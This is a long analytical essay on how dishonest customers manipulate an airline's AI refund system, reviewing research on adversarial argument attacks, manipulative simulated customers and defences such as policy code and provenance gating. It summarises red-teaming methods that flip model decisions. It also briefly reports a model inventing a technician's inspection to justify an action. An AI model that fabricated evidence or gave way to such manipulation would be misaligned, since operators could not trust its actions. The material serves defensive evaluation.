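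When a customer has a slight cold, the answer to "Is the customer ill?" is yes if any infection counts, and no if the illness has to be bad enough to prevent the trip. Both readings are reasonable and the airline never said which it meant, so a customer who argues for the generous one isn't contradicting anything. "Was the customer too ill to travel on the day of the flight?" leaves much less room for argument, although people can still disagree about "too ill".

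Jev did worst on questions that call for an overall judgement of a long story, and Wang and colleagues give the same explanation, that these questions leave the most unstated. Clearer questions probably won't solve the whole problem, though. When the researchers removed criterion reframing from the attack, it still flipped 15 answers in a smaller set of 58, down from 20, and a drop of that size could be chance.

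Unlike a customer, LEVER had the exact question and Jev's probabilities after each comment. It also needed about 14 queries for each success, and a customer who sent an airline 14 versions of the same claim would attract attention. But successful arguments usually kept working. When the researchers repeated each of the 75 successes five more times, 72 flipped the answer every time. One persistent person could therefore find an argument and post it on a travel forum for others to use.

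Customers may have some advantages too. Jev read the comments as labelled remarks from outsiders, next to a separate record of the case, whereas an airline's customer writes the record. A small model wrote the comments. In a smaller set of questions, using a stronger model raised the share of answers flipped by comments that passed the fact check from 34% to 58%. The researchers also attacked five other decision models, and all were easier to move than Jev. But the experiment used stories, passages and film reviews, and nobody stood to gain money. An airline would have to repeat it with its own questions and realistic claims to learn its own rate.

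### How far to trust simulated customers

All of this assumes a language model can stand in for a customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and showed little real confusion, and when the service model made a mistake, they changed course instead of objecting. As a result, the service model completed more tasks with simulated customers than with people.

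This matters most when the test simulates honest customers. A simulated customer with flu gives the date, symptoms and booking number in two tidy sentences, while a real one may write mainly about the ruined holiday. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulators were an especially poor substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A test could therefore miss wrongful refusals that mainly affect these groups. They also found that the success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer.

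It is harder to say which way simulation biases the dishonest half, because the people in these two studies played ordinary customers. Real cheats may be cleverer or lazier than simulated ones. An airline could pay staff or volunteers a small bonus for each forbidden refund they get out of the test system, and see whether they do better than the simulator.

Swapping the model that plays the customer is an easy check. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in that role, the average failure rate of three models fell by 3.4 points and their ranking stayed the same. But individual cases ended the same way only 77–85% of the time, so one failed conversation is weak evidence about a single case. Some flaws in simulators are hard to spot. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested three existing ways of checking simulators, and all three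 missed a simulated user that gave one service model more favourable feedback than the others.

Sometimes the simulator refuses to play a dishonest customer. It did so in eight of the 918 main conversations in TACT-Bench, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues excluded those from the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 later played the same eight customers, the shop's model failed every time. An airline that recorded such refusals as resisted attacks would overestimate how robust its front end is.

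The precision of these tests depends more on the number of scenarios than on the number of conversations. TACT-Bench has nine versions of each scenario, but a model that fails one version tends to fail the others. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol all failed the same two scenarios in every version they completed. Once the researchers allowed for this, the margin of error on a single model's failure rate was about 18 points either way. Claude Opus 4.8's measured rate was 28%, so its true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 46%.

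Even a perfect result would prove less than it seems to. If the airline tests *n* unrelated scenarios, picked at random from those that customers will try, and none of them succeeds, the highest true success rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 20 scenarios this is 14%, and with 100 it is 3%. Running the same 20 scenarios another ten times wouldn't lower the 14%, so the airline should spend most of its effort thinking up new scenarios.

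## Deciding which facts a customer's word may settle

The airline learns from testing how often its front end pays people it shouldn't. An easy way to lower that rate is to stop asking the front end questions the airline can answer from its own records. For the remaining questions, the airline has to decide when a customer's word is enough.

### Listing the facts and their sources

The airline should start from its refund rule and list every fact that must be true before it pays. A claim of illness combines several of these facts. The customer whose friend moved the party does have a cold, but a $400 refund is correct only if the cold was also bad enough to stop the trip and was the reason the customer stayed home.

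Each fact then needs a source, which can be the airline's own records, a third party such as a clinic, the customer alone, or the model's judgement. Finally, the airline ranks the facts by how much a customer gains from a wrong answer and how easily they can get one. This is the list for the refund rule, with the riskiest facts at the top:

| Fact | Source | Gain from a wrong answer | How a customer could get it |
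|---|---|---|---|
| The customer was ill on the travel date | The customer alone, or sometimes a doctor | $400 | One false sentence |
| The illness was bad enough to stop the trip | The model's judgement | $400 | An argument, with no false statement |
| The illness was the reason for not flying | The customer alone | $400 | Leaving out the party |
| The airline cancelled the flight | Flight records | $400 | One false sentence, which a lookup exposes |
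| The booking belongs to this customer | Booking records | $400 | Stealing someone else's booking details |
| The ticket cost $400 | Payment records | The difference in fare | No way, if code reads the fare |
| The customer's plans changed | The customer alone | $0 | No reason to try |

The airline can take the customer's word for a change of plans, because claiming one gains the customer nothing. It should still ask a follow-up question before refusing the request, since some people, like the woman with the migraine, put themselves in this category by mistake.

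Real policies need more facts, but records can often settle most of them. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorts the 43 rules of a sample airline policy from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by the evidence each rule needs. In that classification, code could check 14 of the rules from the proposed action alone and another 10 by looking something up. The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation.

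Some of those 19 rules can't be gamed. One requires the customer to agree before the model changes a booking. The transcript is enough to verify this, because a customer agrees by saying yes. But if a customer reports a fever, the transcript proves only that they reported it, not that they have one.

Splitting a rule into facts can greatly reduce the number of customers whose word matters. The sample policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked in the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. Records settle the first three conditions and show who bought insurance, so the customer's reason matters only for insured customers who meet none of the first three. Nakash and colleagues suggest that CRAFT, their simulated dishonest customer, could falsely claim to have bought insurance. That lie can't work if code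 checks the booking for insurance.

### Turning the policy into code

Once the airline knows which facts its records settle, it can write code that checks them before any money moves. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes Tool-Guard, a system that produces much of this code by turning the written policy into small programs before the service opens. When the front end tries to cancel a booking or pay a refund, the matching program runs first and can block the action.

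Translating a policy into code can introduce errors. In one translation, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every action, including the two lookups that authenticate the user, so no conversation could get started. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives this example and describes a compiler that looks for such errors. The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the rules that a language model had drafted from an airline policy, and 13% of those from a retail policy.

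With the corrected rules, 2.6% of the model's changes to airline bookings broke the policy (3 of 116), down from 66.3% (234 of 353). The model also made about a third as many changes. The simulated customers weren't trying to cheat.

Yu and colleagues' gate takes facts only from records and the customer's messages, and ignores anything the model asserts. A model therefore can't satisfy a rule by inventing a technician's inspection, as Mistral-Large-3 did with the damaged sofa. A customer might still be able to invent one unless the rule requires the inspection to appear in the technician's records.

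### A second model that reads the conversation

Policy-Guard, which Kang and colleagues built, uses a second language model to check each change the front end tries to make. The second model receives the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the change or sends it back with a note about what is missing. It is instructed to trust values that a lookup has confirmed over values that the customer has claimed.

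Kang and colleagues prove that a check which sees only the proposed action must sometimes do worse than one that also sees the conversation. Let *Y* be 1 if an action *A* complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* (here not the detection probability) be the chance that it complies, given both the action and the conversation. A check that sees only the action gives it a score *g*(*A*) between 0 and 1. The smallest average squared error it can achieve is

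$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(A))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)\big]$$

Suppose half of all cancellations follow a customer's clear agreement and the other half follow no agreement. The action looks the same in both cases, so a check based on the action alone can do no better than score every cancellation 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. All of that error comes from the last term, and it disappears if the check can read the conversation.

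Reading the conversation more carefully does not reduce the other term, *p*(1 − *p*). If all 1,000 customers who cancel with the airline in a month send the same message about a fever, and 300 of them are ill, then *p* is 0.3 for each customer and the error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The airline can reduce this error only with evidence from outside the conversation.

In a test on 50 airline tasks, Policy-Guard raised the share of tasks that each model got right in all four attempts. The share rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool-Guard also helped GPT-5.4, but it made the other two models do worse because it blocked too many legitimate changes.

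The researchers also had simulated customers falsely say either that a supervisor had approved the request or that they had already proved their identity, both of which a lookup could disprove. With Policy-Guard, GPT-5.4 handled all 24 forbidden requests correctly every time when customers told neither lie, 21 when they claimed approval, and 23 when they claimed to have proved their identity. Without Policy-Guard, the numbers were 18, 18 and 17, in the same order. So the second model helped a lot, but a false claim of approval sometimes influenced it, whereas code that looked for the supervisor's approval in the records would not find one.

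### Splitting the questions between code and a decision model

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which combines the two approaches. Code checks dates, amounts and other facts in the records, while a decision model called Kev, an open-source model similar to Jev, answers questions that depend on the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the checks for an airline policy, including 86 yes-or-no questions about six kinds of action. One question about cancellations is whether the customer asked to cancel or was only inquiring. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only when Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

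With GPT-4.1 as the front end, the share of airline tasks done correctly rose from 50% to 72%. Code alone raised it to 68%, and Kev's questions alone to 57%. This was a single run of 50 tasks, so the difference between 72% and 68% is two tasks. Results for other models were mixed. In a separate sample, 42 of 101 wrong actions passed all the compiled questions, because the questions covered the policy but not what the customer had asked for.

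JevAct's telephone-support version includes an instruction that would be useful to the airline, which is not to count a condition as ruled out if nobody has discussed it. A customer who leaves out the party is relying on the airline to assume that nothing else changed. If the checklist includes "Did anything else about the trip change?" and silence counts as unanswered, the front end has to ask the customer.

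The developers tested JevAct for reliability with ordinary simulated customers, so its results don't show how well it resists gaming. It is probably easier to game because, after it has sent an action back twice, it lets the next attempt through without a check. This keeps an honest conversation from getting stuck, but a dishonest customer who kept pressing might benefit. An airline could send the case to a member of staff instead.

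### How the defences did against dishonest customers

Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested both Tool-Guard and Policy-Guard against the manipulative shoppers in TACT-Bench. These are the averages for six models, along with the combined score, which also counts how well each model served honest customers:

| | Failures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.3% | 54.7% |
| Tool-Guard | 30.9% | 63.3% |
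| Policy-Guard | 29.9% | 56.8% |

Failures fell by 8.4 points with Tool-Guard and by 9.4 with Policy-Guard. Tool-Guard did much better on the combined score, while Kang and colleagues found the reverse on the airline tasks. The difference may be that the researchers here wrote the programs by hand for the shop's policy. An airline therefore shouldn't choose between code and a second model based on somebody else's benchmark.

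These failures still include conversations in which the model resisted the manipulation but did not reach the permitted outcome. Claude Opus 4.8, which rarely took a forbidden action, improved by less than 3 points with either defence. The three models that took the most forbidden actions improved by about 12 to 14 points. This suggests the defences prevented many forbidden actions but few of the other failures.

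Tool-Guard received the shop's records and the proposed action but not the conversation, so it could miss violations that appear only there. Suppose an airline customer mentions the moved party, gets a refusal and then writes that they have flu. The front end records an illness, and nothing in the airline's database contradicts it. A model that reads the conversation can detect that the story changed, but only if the customer mentioned the party.

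Changing only the front end's instructions is easier than adding a check, but the results from CRAFT aren't encouraging. Nakash and colleagues tried three such changes on five models. The table shows how often, on average, CRAFT got the forbidden action.

| Change to the instructions | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 85% |
| Say that the policy outranks the customer | 64.0% | 84% |
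| Repeat the whole policy before each reply | 56.8% | 79% |
| Repeat only the relevant rules before each reply | 51.5% | 76% |

Repeating the relevant rules worked best for GPT-4o, where CRAFT's success fell from 70.0% to 36.2%. Even then, CRAFT succeeded within four attempts in 55.0% of cases. None of the changes lowered its single-attempt success against DeepSeek-V3.

### Deciding again without the customer's argument

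Wang and colleagues, who showed how often reframing changes a decision model's answer, also propose a defence called the Provenance Gate, which works without judging the argument. The service labels each piece of text with its source and decides which sources may affect the outcome. The gate removes text from all other sources, runs the model again on the same question and uses that answer. If the answer with all the text included was different, the gate flags a possible manipulation.

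Suppose a flight left five hours late and a customer argues that such a long delay amounts to a cancellation. The argument leads the front end to pick "the airline cancelled the flight". The gate removes the argument and reruns the question with only the flight record, which shows a late departure. The model now classifies the flight as not cancelled, and the customer doesn't get the $400. A lookup in code would settle this fact more simply. The gate is more useful when the record is prose that a model has to interpret, such as a mechanic's report on a damaged suitcase.

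The proof that this works is short. Let *s* be the original record, *A* the text added by authorised sources, *U* the text from everyone else, and *q* the question. The gate uses the decision

$$d_T = d\big(M(s \oplus A,\ q)\big)$$

where *M* is the model, *d* reads a decision from its answer, and ⊕ means adding text to the record. *U* doesn't appear anywhere on the right, so nothing an outsider writes can change the result, even if the outsider knows exactly how the gate works. The gate also sends some cases to a person, for instance when an authorised source seems to be changing the rule instead of supplying a fact. That step doesn't use *U* either.

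The proof assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same input and that the labels are correct. It doesn't show that the model's answer is right. If the model misreads the mechanic's report, the gate will repeat the mistake.

The gate blocked all 75 successful attacks on Jev when the researchers replayed them, but this was nearly guaranteed because Jev had answered all 75 questions correctly before the attack added its comments. The comparison with other defences is more informative. Telling Jev that the comments were unverified opinions, marking them off from the rest of the text or repeating the question after them blocked only 41–57% of the attacks. An attacker can also keep rewriting a comment until it gets past a defence that lets the model read it. When the researchers ran the attack afresh against each of these defences, the number of successes fell by only 24–38%.

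The gate also discards correct information from outsiders. If a customer points out that the mechanic inspected the wrong suitcase, the correction has no effect unless an authorised member of staff takes it up.

### When the customer is the only source

In the illness refund case, the customer's message is the only evidence of the illness. If the gate removes it, the model has a $400 booking and no reason for the missed flight, so it would have to give the same answer to all 1,000 customers who cancel in a month. But authorising customers to report their own illnesses would let false reports through again.

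The airline can still separate a customer's facts from their arguments. It could accept a customer's word on a few set questions, such as when the symptoms began, whether they had a fever and whether anything else about the trip had changed. The gate would then use only those answers. The customer with the slight cold would no longer gain anything by arguing that a considerate person stays off planes, though a customer willing to lie about a fever could still get the refund.

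This works only if the customer's argument is kept out of the answers. If the front end reads the whole message and records "too ill to travel: yes", it may be storing the argument as a fact. Customers should fill in the answers themselves, or the front end should copy only dates, numbers and exact words. Wang and colleagues warn that the gate can't help once the record contains unlabeled text from an outsider.

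### Questions, signatures, documents and confirmation

Narrow factual questions take honest customers a minute or two to answer, and they leave much less room to reframe a case or omit facts. Customers could ask an AI assistant which answers will work, so questions alone won't stop people who are willing to lie.

A signed statement adds a little more protection against false claims. If customers had to sign the sentence "I would have taken this flight if I had not been ill," the customer with the cold would have to tell an outright lie, which many people dislike doing. A signature also makes it easier for the airline to justify a penalty later, but it doesn't help the airline find out who lied. AI tools don't weaken it much, since its effect never depended on the statement being hard to write. It is unclear how many false claims a signature would prevent in a service like this one.

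Documents can have a larger effect because they raise the claim cost. Suppose a healthy customer would have to spend $150 in money and effort to get a doctor's note. With a $100 penalty, the detection probability needed to remove the profit from a false claim becomes

$$p^* = \frac{400 - 150}{400 + 100} = 50\%$$

compared with 78% when the claim cost was $10. With no penalty it falls from 97.5% to 62.5%, and with a $400 penalty it falls from 49% to 31%.

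Image generators and language models could remove this benefit. A customer with no medical knowledge can now produce a plausible doctor's letter, with a letterhead and signature, in a few minutes. If that brings the cost back down to $10, *p*\* with a $100 penalty goes back up to 78%. The 300 sick customers still have to get real notes, and if each note costs $60 in fees and time, together they spend $18,000 a month on a requirement that no longer deters forgers.

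Photographs have the same problem, because a shopper can now add a tear to a photo of an undamaged shirt. Software that looks for signs of AI editing may catch careless forgers, but a forger who can test an image against the software can keep changing it until it passes, much as Wang and colleagues' attack adapted to defences that read its comments. The shop is safer asking for the shirt back and inspecting it.

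A forged note names a clinic and a date, which the airline can check. If the airline asks the clinic about every note and four out of five clinics reply, it will catch 80% of the forgeries, just above the 78% it needs. It should look up the clinic's contact details itself, because a forger can put any phone number on a letter. Until the clinic replies, the airline should label the letter as coming from the customer, who sent it. Otherwise the Provenance Gate would treat a forgery as a doctor's word.

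| Remedy | What it helps against | Burden on honest customers | How AI tools weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow factual questions | Reframing and omission | A minute or two | An assistant can suggest the answers that pay |
| Signed statement | Omission and some lies | A minute or two | Hardly at all |
| Document or photograph | Lies, if forgery is costly | Up to the price of a doctor's visit | Forgery becomes cheap |
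| Confirmation from a clinic | Forged notes and false claims of treatment | A doctor's visit, consent to share medical information, and a wait | Hardly at all, if the airline finds the clinic itself |

For the illness refund, the questions and the signed statement are easy enough to use with everyone. If a customer says they have already seen a doctor, the airline could ask for confirmation, since they have already spent the time and money on the visit. It shouldn't require everyone to see a doctor, because many people with a migraine or a stomach bug never do. Doctors' notes also often rely on the patient's own description of the symptoms, so the clinic can confirm that it wrote the note but not that the patient was too ill to fly.

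## Designing categories and payments that leave less to gain

Many sick customers never see a doctor, so the airline will go on paying some illness refunds on the customer's word alone. It can still change how much a customer gains by claiming illness, because the $400 gap between refunds for illness and for a change of plans comes only from its own refund rule.

### Merging the two reasons

If the airline pays the same amount to everyone who decides not to fly, *G* is zero and nobody gains by misdescribing their case. It also no longer matters if the front end confuses illness with a change of plans. The woman with the migraine could write that something had come up and still get her money.

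The drawback is that the airline can no longer treat sick customers better. If 200 customers are ill in a month and 800 have changed their plans, the correct refunds total $80,000. Sharing that equally among all 1,000 gives each customer $80, so a sick customer gets $320 less than under the current rule.

Merging looks better if the current rule already pays a lot of people by mistake. Suppose 40% of the 800 falsely claim to be ill and the airline believes them. It then pays 520 refunds, or $208,000, and could instead pay everyone $208 for the same total. The 480 customers who told the truth about their plans would gain $208 each, but the 200 sick customers would lose $192 each, as would the 320 who lied.

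### Closing part of the gap

The airline could instead pay $300 for illness and $200 for a change of plans. A lie then gains $100. With a claim cost of $10 and a penalty of $100, the detection probability that removes the profit falls from 78% to

$$p^* = \frac{100 - 10}{100 + 100} = 45\%$$

Paying $100 for illness and nothing for a change of plans has the same effect on liars, at the expense of the sick.

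| Refund for illness | Refund for a change of plans | Gain from lying | *p*\* with a $100 penalty | Payout if everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $0 | $400 | 78% | $80,000 |
| $300 | $200 | $100 | 45% | $220,000 |
| $100 | $0 | $100 | 45% | $20,000 |
| $200 | $200 | $0 | No checks needed | $200,000 |

If everyone tells the truth, the $300 and $200 rule costs the airline $140,000 more than the old rule, because 800 people who used to get nothing now get $200 each. Under the old rule, the airline would lose $320,000 if all 800 lied successfully, so the new rule saves money only if more than 140/320, or about 44%, of them would otherwise have falsely claimed illness and got the refund.

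Even that assumes the new rule stops all the lying. If half the liars keep lying, at a cost of $100 each, the break-even share rises to 50%. If they all do, it rises to 58%.

Reducing the gain from lying would stop some people even without checks. In the earlier invented example, 40% of customers with changed plans would lie for $400, but only half of those would lie for $100, because the rest dislike lying too much. Without checks, the airline would pay $208,000 under the old rule and $236,000 under the new one, so repricing would halve the number of lies but cost $28,000 more. A partial refund might also persuade more people to cancel, although the airline could resell some of their seats.

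### What Medicare dropped and what it paid alike

Medicare both merged and dropped categories in V28, its new model for scoring members of private insurance plans, which it phased in between 2024 and 2026. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, wanted to pay only for conditions that predict costs reliably and to make the scores less sensitive to doctors' and insurers' discretion over what to record, according to its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2024 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2023). The principle behind this, as quoted by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, covers "intentional or unintentional discretionary coding variation", so Medicare could drop a category without showing that anyone had lied.

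V28 stopped paying for protein-calorie malnutrition, angina, and a narrowing of the leg arteries that causes pain when walking. It also set one payment for all three diabetes categories and another for three heart failure categories. The American College of Cardiology (2023), which lists these changes, objected that they could distort the assessment of patients' risk.

MedPAC (2024) points out that the heart failure categories are the lower three of six severity levels. The upper three include end-stage heart failure, artificial hearts and heart transplants. Doctors have some discretion in grading ordinary heart failure, but very little in recording a transplant. The airline could likewise pay the same amount for categories that depend on judgement and keep different amounts for those it can confirm with hard evidence.

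Johnson (2026), in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, scored the same people under the old model and the new one, V28. In 2024, members of private plans scored 18% higher than similar people in traditional Medicare under the old model, and 9% higher under V28. Medicare based only a third of that year's payments on V28, which still saved about $10 billion.

The insurers that had coded most heavily generally lost most. Those more than 25% above traditional Medicare under the old model fell by 23 points on average, while those 10–15% above fell by 5.5. (The pattern isn't perfectly neat, since insurers only 0–5% above fell by 7.9.)

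Doctors had made these diagnoses before V28 affected any payment, so the comparison doesn't show how insurers will adapt. V28 also used newer cost data and regrouped many diagnoses, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from dropping some categories or setting equal payments for others.

Insurers still have plenty of room to code more heavily. Johnson looked at the ten conditions that had contributed most to the gap. The diagnoses V28 dropped accounted for 30% of the difference in how often the two sides recorded these conditions. The other 70% remains, mainly in diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and severe obesity. Equal payments remove the reward for upgrading plain diabetes to diabetes with complications, but an insurer still earns more for a member with diabetes than for one without.

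MedPAC (2026) estimates that a 2014 Medicare revision narrowed the coding gap by 2 to 2.5 percentage points, partly by removing categories. The gap then grew from about 10% in 2015 to 17% in 2023.

The same letter shows how easily a new requirement can fail. Starting in 2027, Medicare proposed to ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that the insurer had not linked to a particular visit, and it expected this to save 1.5% of payments. But MedPAC found that 80% of the unlinked reviews in 2023 matched a visit by the same patient on the same dates. Insurers could add the missing links, so MedPAC expects a much smaller saving. Dropping a category is harder to get around because insurers can't get paid for it by submitting more paperwork.

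### Real illnesses that stop earning money

Dropping a diagnosis also removes the extra payment for people who really have it. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics cites a study in which malnourished patients stayed in hospital for 15 days and well-nourished ones for 10, and argues that malnutrition affects minority and rural communities most. Physicians for MA Beneficiaries (2024), whose members treat many low- and middle-income patients, claim that V28 disproportionately harms those patients. Both groups have a professional interest in the payments, but part of their case can be supported with simple arithmetic.

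If Medicare drops a disease from its payment formula, insurers no longer gain by inventing diagnoses of it, but they do gain by avoiding people who have it. Suppose 1,000 patients cost $7,000 each, and 100 of them have a disease that adds $3,000 each. Without the disease in the formula, Medicare pays the average of $7,300 for everyone. An insurer with 200 such patients among its 1,000 members then spends $7.6 million and receives $7.3 million, a loss of $300 per member. An insurer with none of these patients makes $300 per member.

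### Slopes instead of jumps

When a claim involves an amount, the airline can make the payment rise gradually with that amount rather than jump at a cutoff. If it instead pays $400 for a suitcase with at least $500 of damage and nothing for less, a customer with $480 of damage gains $400 by adding $20 to the estimate. The cutoff in Colombia's poverty score creates the same temptation.

If the airline instead pays 40 cents per dollar of damage, up to $400, the extra $20 earns only $8. The customer could still claim $1,000 and gain $208, but that takes a much bigger lie. But somebody with $700 of damage, who had no reason to exaggerate under the old rule, now gains 40 cents for every dollar they add, up to the cap. This sliding payment tempts more people to exaggerate, but less strongly. It works well if big exaggerations are much riskier or more uncomfortable than small ones. If customers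 can type any number with equal ease, they will all claim $1,000.

### Giving less weight to what people can inflate

A payment schedule with a gentler slope reduces exaggeration but underpays large losses. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) shows how to balance the two. According to the summary of that result in *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026), a decision-maker using a linear rule should commit to giving manipulable information less weight than it seems to deserve.

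In a simple version, the airline pays a fixed amount plus *w* dollars for each dollar claimed. True losses differ between customers, with a standard deviation of $100. Customers exaggerate in proportion to *w*. At *w* = 1, their exaggerations also have a standard deviation of $100 and are unrelated to their true losses. If the airline sets the fixed amount so that it pays the right total, the average squared error is

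$$100^2(1-w)^2 + 100^2 w^4$$

The first part arises because the airline doesn't fully compensate customers for differences in their true losses. The second arises because customers exaggerate in proportion to *w*, and the airline multiplies that exaggeration by *w* again when it pays.

The best weight is about 0.59, with a typical error of $54. Believing claims fully (*w* = 1) or ignoring them (*w* = 0) gives an error of $100. An analyst who kept refitting the weight to the latest claims would end up at about 0.68, because ordinary statistics don't account for people exaggerating less when the weight is lower. This mistake adds only about $2 to the error here. If exaggerations varied ten times as much, the best weight would be 0.16 and the error $88, so the claims would be almost useless.

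Inflated claims cause harm when customers inflate them by different amounts. If every customer added $200, the airline could subtract $200 from every claim. But if only most customers add it, the same deduction underpays the honest ones.

The airline can't scale the illness refund to an amount, but it could scale it to the evidence. Suppose it pays $400 for an illness that a clinic confirms, $100 for one that rests on the customer's word and nothing for a change of plans. A customer who lies without evidence then gains only $100, so *p*\* is 45% again. If half of the 200 sick customers have seen a doctor, the payout to honest customers is $50,000. That is $30,000 less than under the original rule, and the whole loss falls on sick customers who didn't see a doctor. Some of them would see one next time just to get the other $300.

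### Job applicants who use AI

Employers face a similar problem with cover letters and take-home assignments. In October 2026, Qian and Yu published a model of an employer who fills a fixed number of jobs. The employer sees each applicant's qualifications and work history and can also ask for a report, such as a cover letter. Applicants can inflate their reports, and some can do so more easily than others.

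Suppose a job is worth 1 to each applicant, and an applicant who inflates a report loses the square of the ratio of the inflation to their skill at inflating. The employer demands a report of at least 10. An applicant with a true ability of 4 and a skill of 5 would have to inflate by 6 and lose (6/5)² = 1.44, which is more than the job is worth, so they give up. Another with an ability of only 1 but a skill of 10 loses (9/10)² = 0.81 and gets the job, despite being less able.

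Qian and Yu prove that as differences in this skill grow, the best rule comes closer to hiring on records alone. This holds even for complicated rules that let applicants choose among reports, each with its own chance of a job. The effect depends on how widely the skill varies among people with similar records, so a tool that makes everybody equally better at inflating does not produce it by itself.

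For large but finite differences, they propose a rule with two tracks. The employer hires people with the strongest records directly, without asking for anything more. Some applicants with weaker records can then choose to submit a report so demanding that few people pass, and those who do are good. If nobody has a skill above 10, a required report of 14 keeps out everyone with an ability below 4, because they would have to spend more than the job is worth.

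This simple rule captures nearly all the benefit that any rule could get from reports, though that benefit shrinks as skill differences grow. Adding an easier report that gives a smaller chance of a job sometimes helps. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, a second report with a 16% chance of a job raised the benefit by at least 3.6%.

The two-track rule depends on a limit to how well people can inflate, which an employer may not know when AI tools change every few months. The model also assumes that, among people with similar records, skill at inflating is unrelated to skill at the job. Qian and Yu mention evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, which might make this assumption false.

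The airline could use the same structure, paying automatically when its records are enough to settle the case and offering other customers an optional route, such as confirmation from a clinic. Asking only for a customer's own account of a fever wouldn't be demanding enough.

### Names that outweigh definitions

If the airline keeps separate categories, it has to give the typed decision model a name and a definition for each one. It might name one category "illness" and define it as being too ill to travel on the day of the flight. The customer with the slight cold fits the name but not the definition.

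Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, swapped the definitions of two options and changed nothing else. A model that followed the definitions would switch names, so its answer would keep the same meaning. When the names were "yes" and "no", Jev's answer took the opposite meaning in 32.5% of 1,200 cases, compared with 2.1% when they were 0 and 1. For Laya, an open model that works like Jev, the figures were 76.9% and 6.5%. A company is unlikely to define "yes" to mean no, so these rates overstate the danger for ordinary categories.

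In a milder test, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026, *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*) wrote support tickets and put the rule for escalating them only in the definitions. One version of Laya got 74.2% right when the options were named "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were named A and B. Deleting the definitions made no real difference to its accuracy on three ordinary classification tasks.

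Azizi and colleagues traced the problem to how software writes the options into the model's input. Laya puts each option's name before its definition. A similar model, VON, uses only the definition, and changing the names had no effect on it. Removing the names from Laya's input eliminated the effect, and adding them to VON's input produced it. The researchers couldn't inspect Jev because its code is closed. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a later paper on the same dispute, reports no earlier study of what happens inside such a model.

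Using letters as category names can lower accuracy. Laya's accuracy fell by about 5 points on Azizi and colleagues' ordinary tasks, and from 56.4% to 27.8% when Sun and colleagues tried letters on questions with 3 to 16 options. Letters seem to help when the definitions contain a rule that the names don't, and to hurt when the names carry useful information.

The airline can check its own model by asking the same question twice, with different category names but the same definitions. If the probabilities change, the names are influencing the answer. Telling the model to ignore the names helped very little in Azizi and colleagues' tests. Changing the name to match the definition may work better, for example by replacing "illness" with "too ill to fly". Neither study tried this, but it would remove the conflict between the name and the definition.

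Negated questions can also produce wrong answers. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of a question, all four models they tested gave nearly the same probability as they had without it, so their answers to the negated questions were backwards. The airline should ask whether the customer was too ill to fly, not whether it is false that they could have flown.

An "unclear" option may not help much either. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) tested nine decision models on customers' requests. Eight of them recognised only 6–27% of the requests that fitted none of the listed options. Jev was 92.1% accurate on requests that did fit one. The airline could first ask the model separately whether the message gives any reason for not flying, and test whether it answers that more reliably.

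### Publishing the criteria or hiding them

Customers can aim for a category only if they know or guess that it benefits them. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that helps to show when secrecy works. Two-thirds of applicants deserve to be accepted. The other third can imitate them, but the effort uses up 75% of the value of being accepted. If the rule is public, they all do it, and the company wrongly accepts a third of its applicants. If they think there is only an even chance that what they imitate counts, the effort isn't worth it, and the company gets every case right.

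Cohen and colleagues also show that a company can sometimes do best by revealing part of its rule. An employer might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover but not the questions. That can help candidates who know the subject without telling the others enough to pass.

The airline gains little from keeping the rule secret. A false illness claim costs the customer $10 and could earn $400, so without checks it is worth trying if the customer thinks there is more than a 2.5% chance that illness pays. Almost anybody would guess that it does. Even if the claim could earn only $100, the chance would need to be just over 10%. Secrecy is more useful when faking is expensive and the rule is hard to guess.

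Hiding a rule can also backfire. According to Cohen and colleagues, Ghalme and colleagues showed that hiding a rule can increase a company's errors, and Bechavod and colleagues studied people who learn about a hidden rule from others like themselves. When people learn this way, groups with less information can get worse decisions. For example, customers who don't read travel forums may never learn that a migraine counts.

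*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a company that keeps revising its rule while people know only past versions. If the current rule were public, the standard assumption is that people who couldn't meet it would leave their details alone, so the company would see their true details and learn from them. When the rule is hidden, they may change their details anyway in the hope of meeting an earlier version, and the company then can't tell what they started with.

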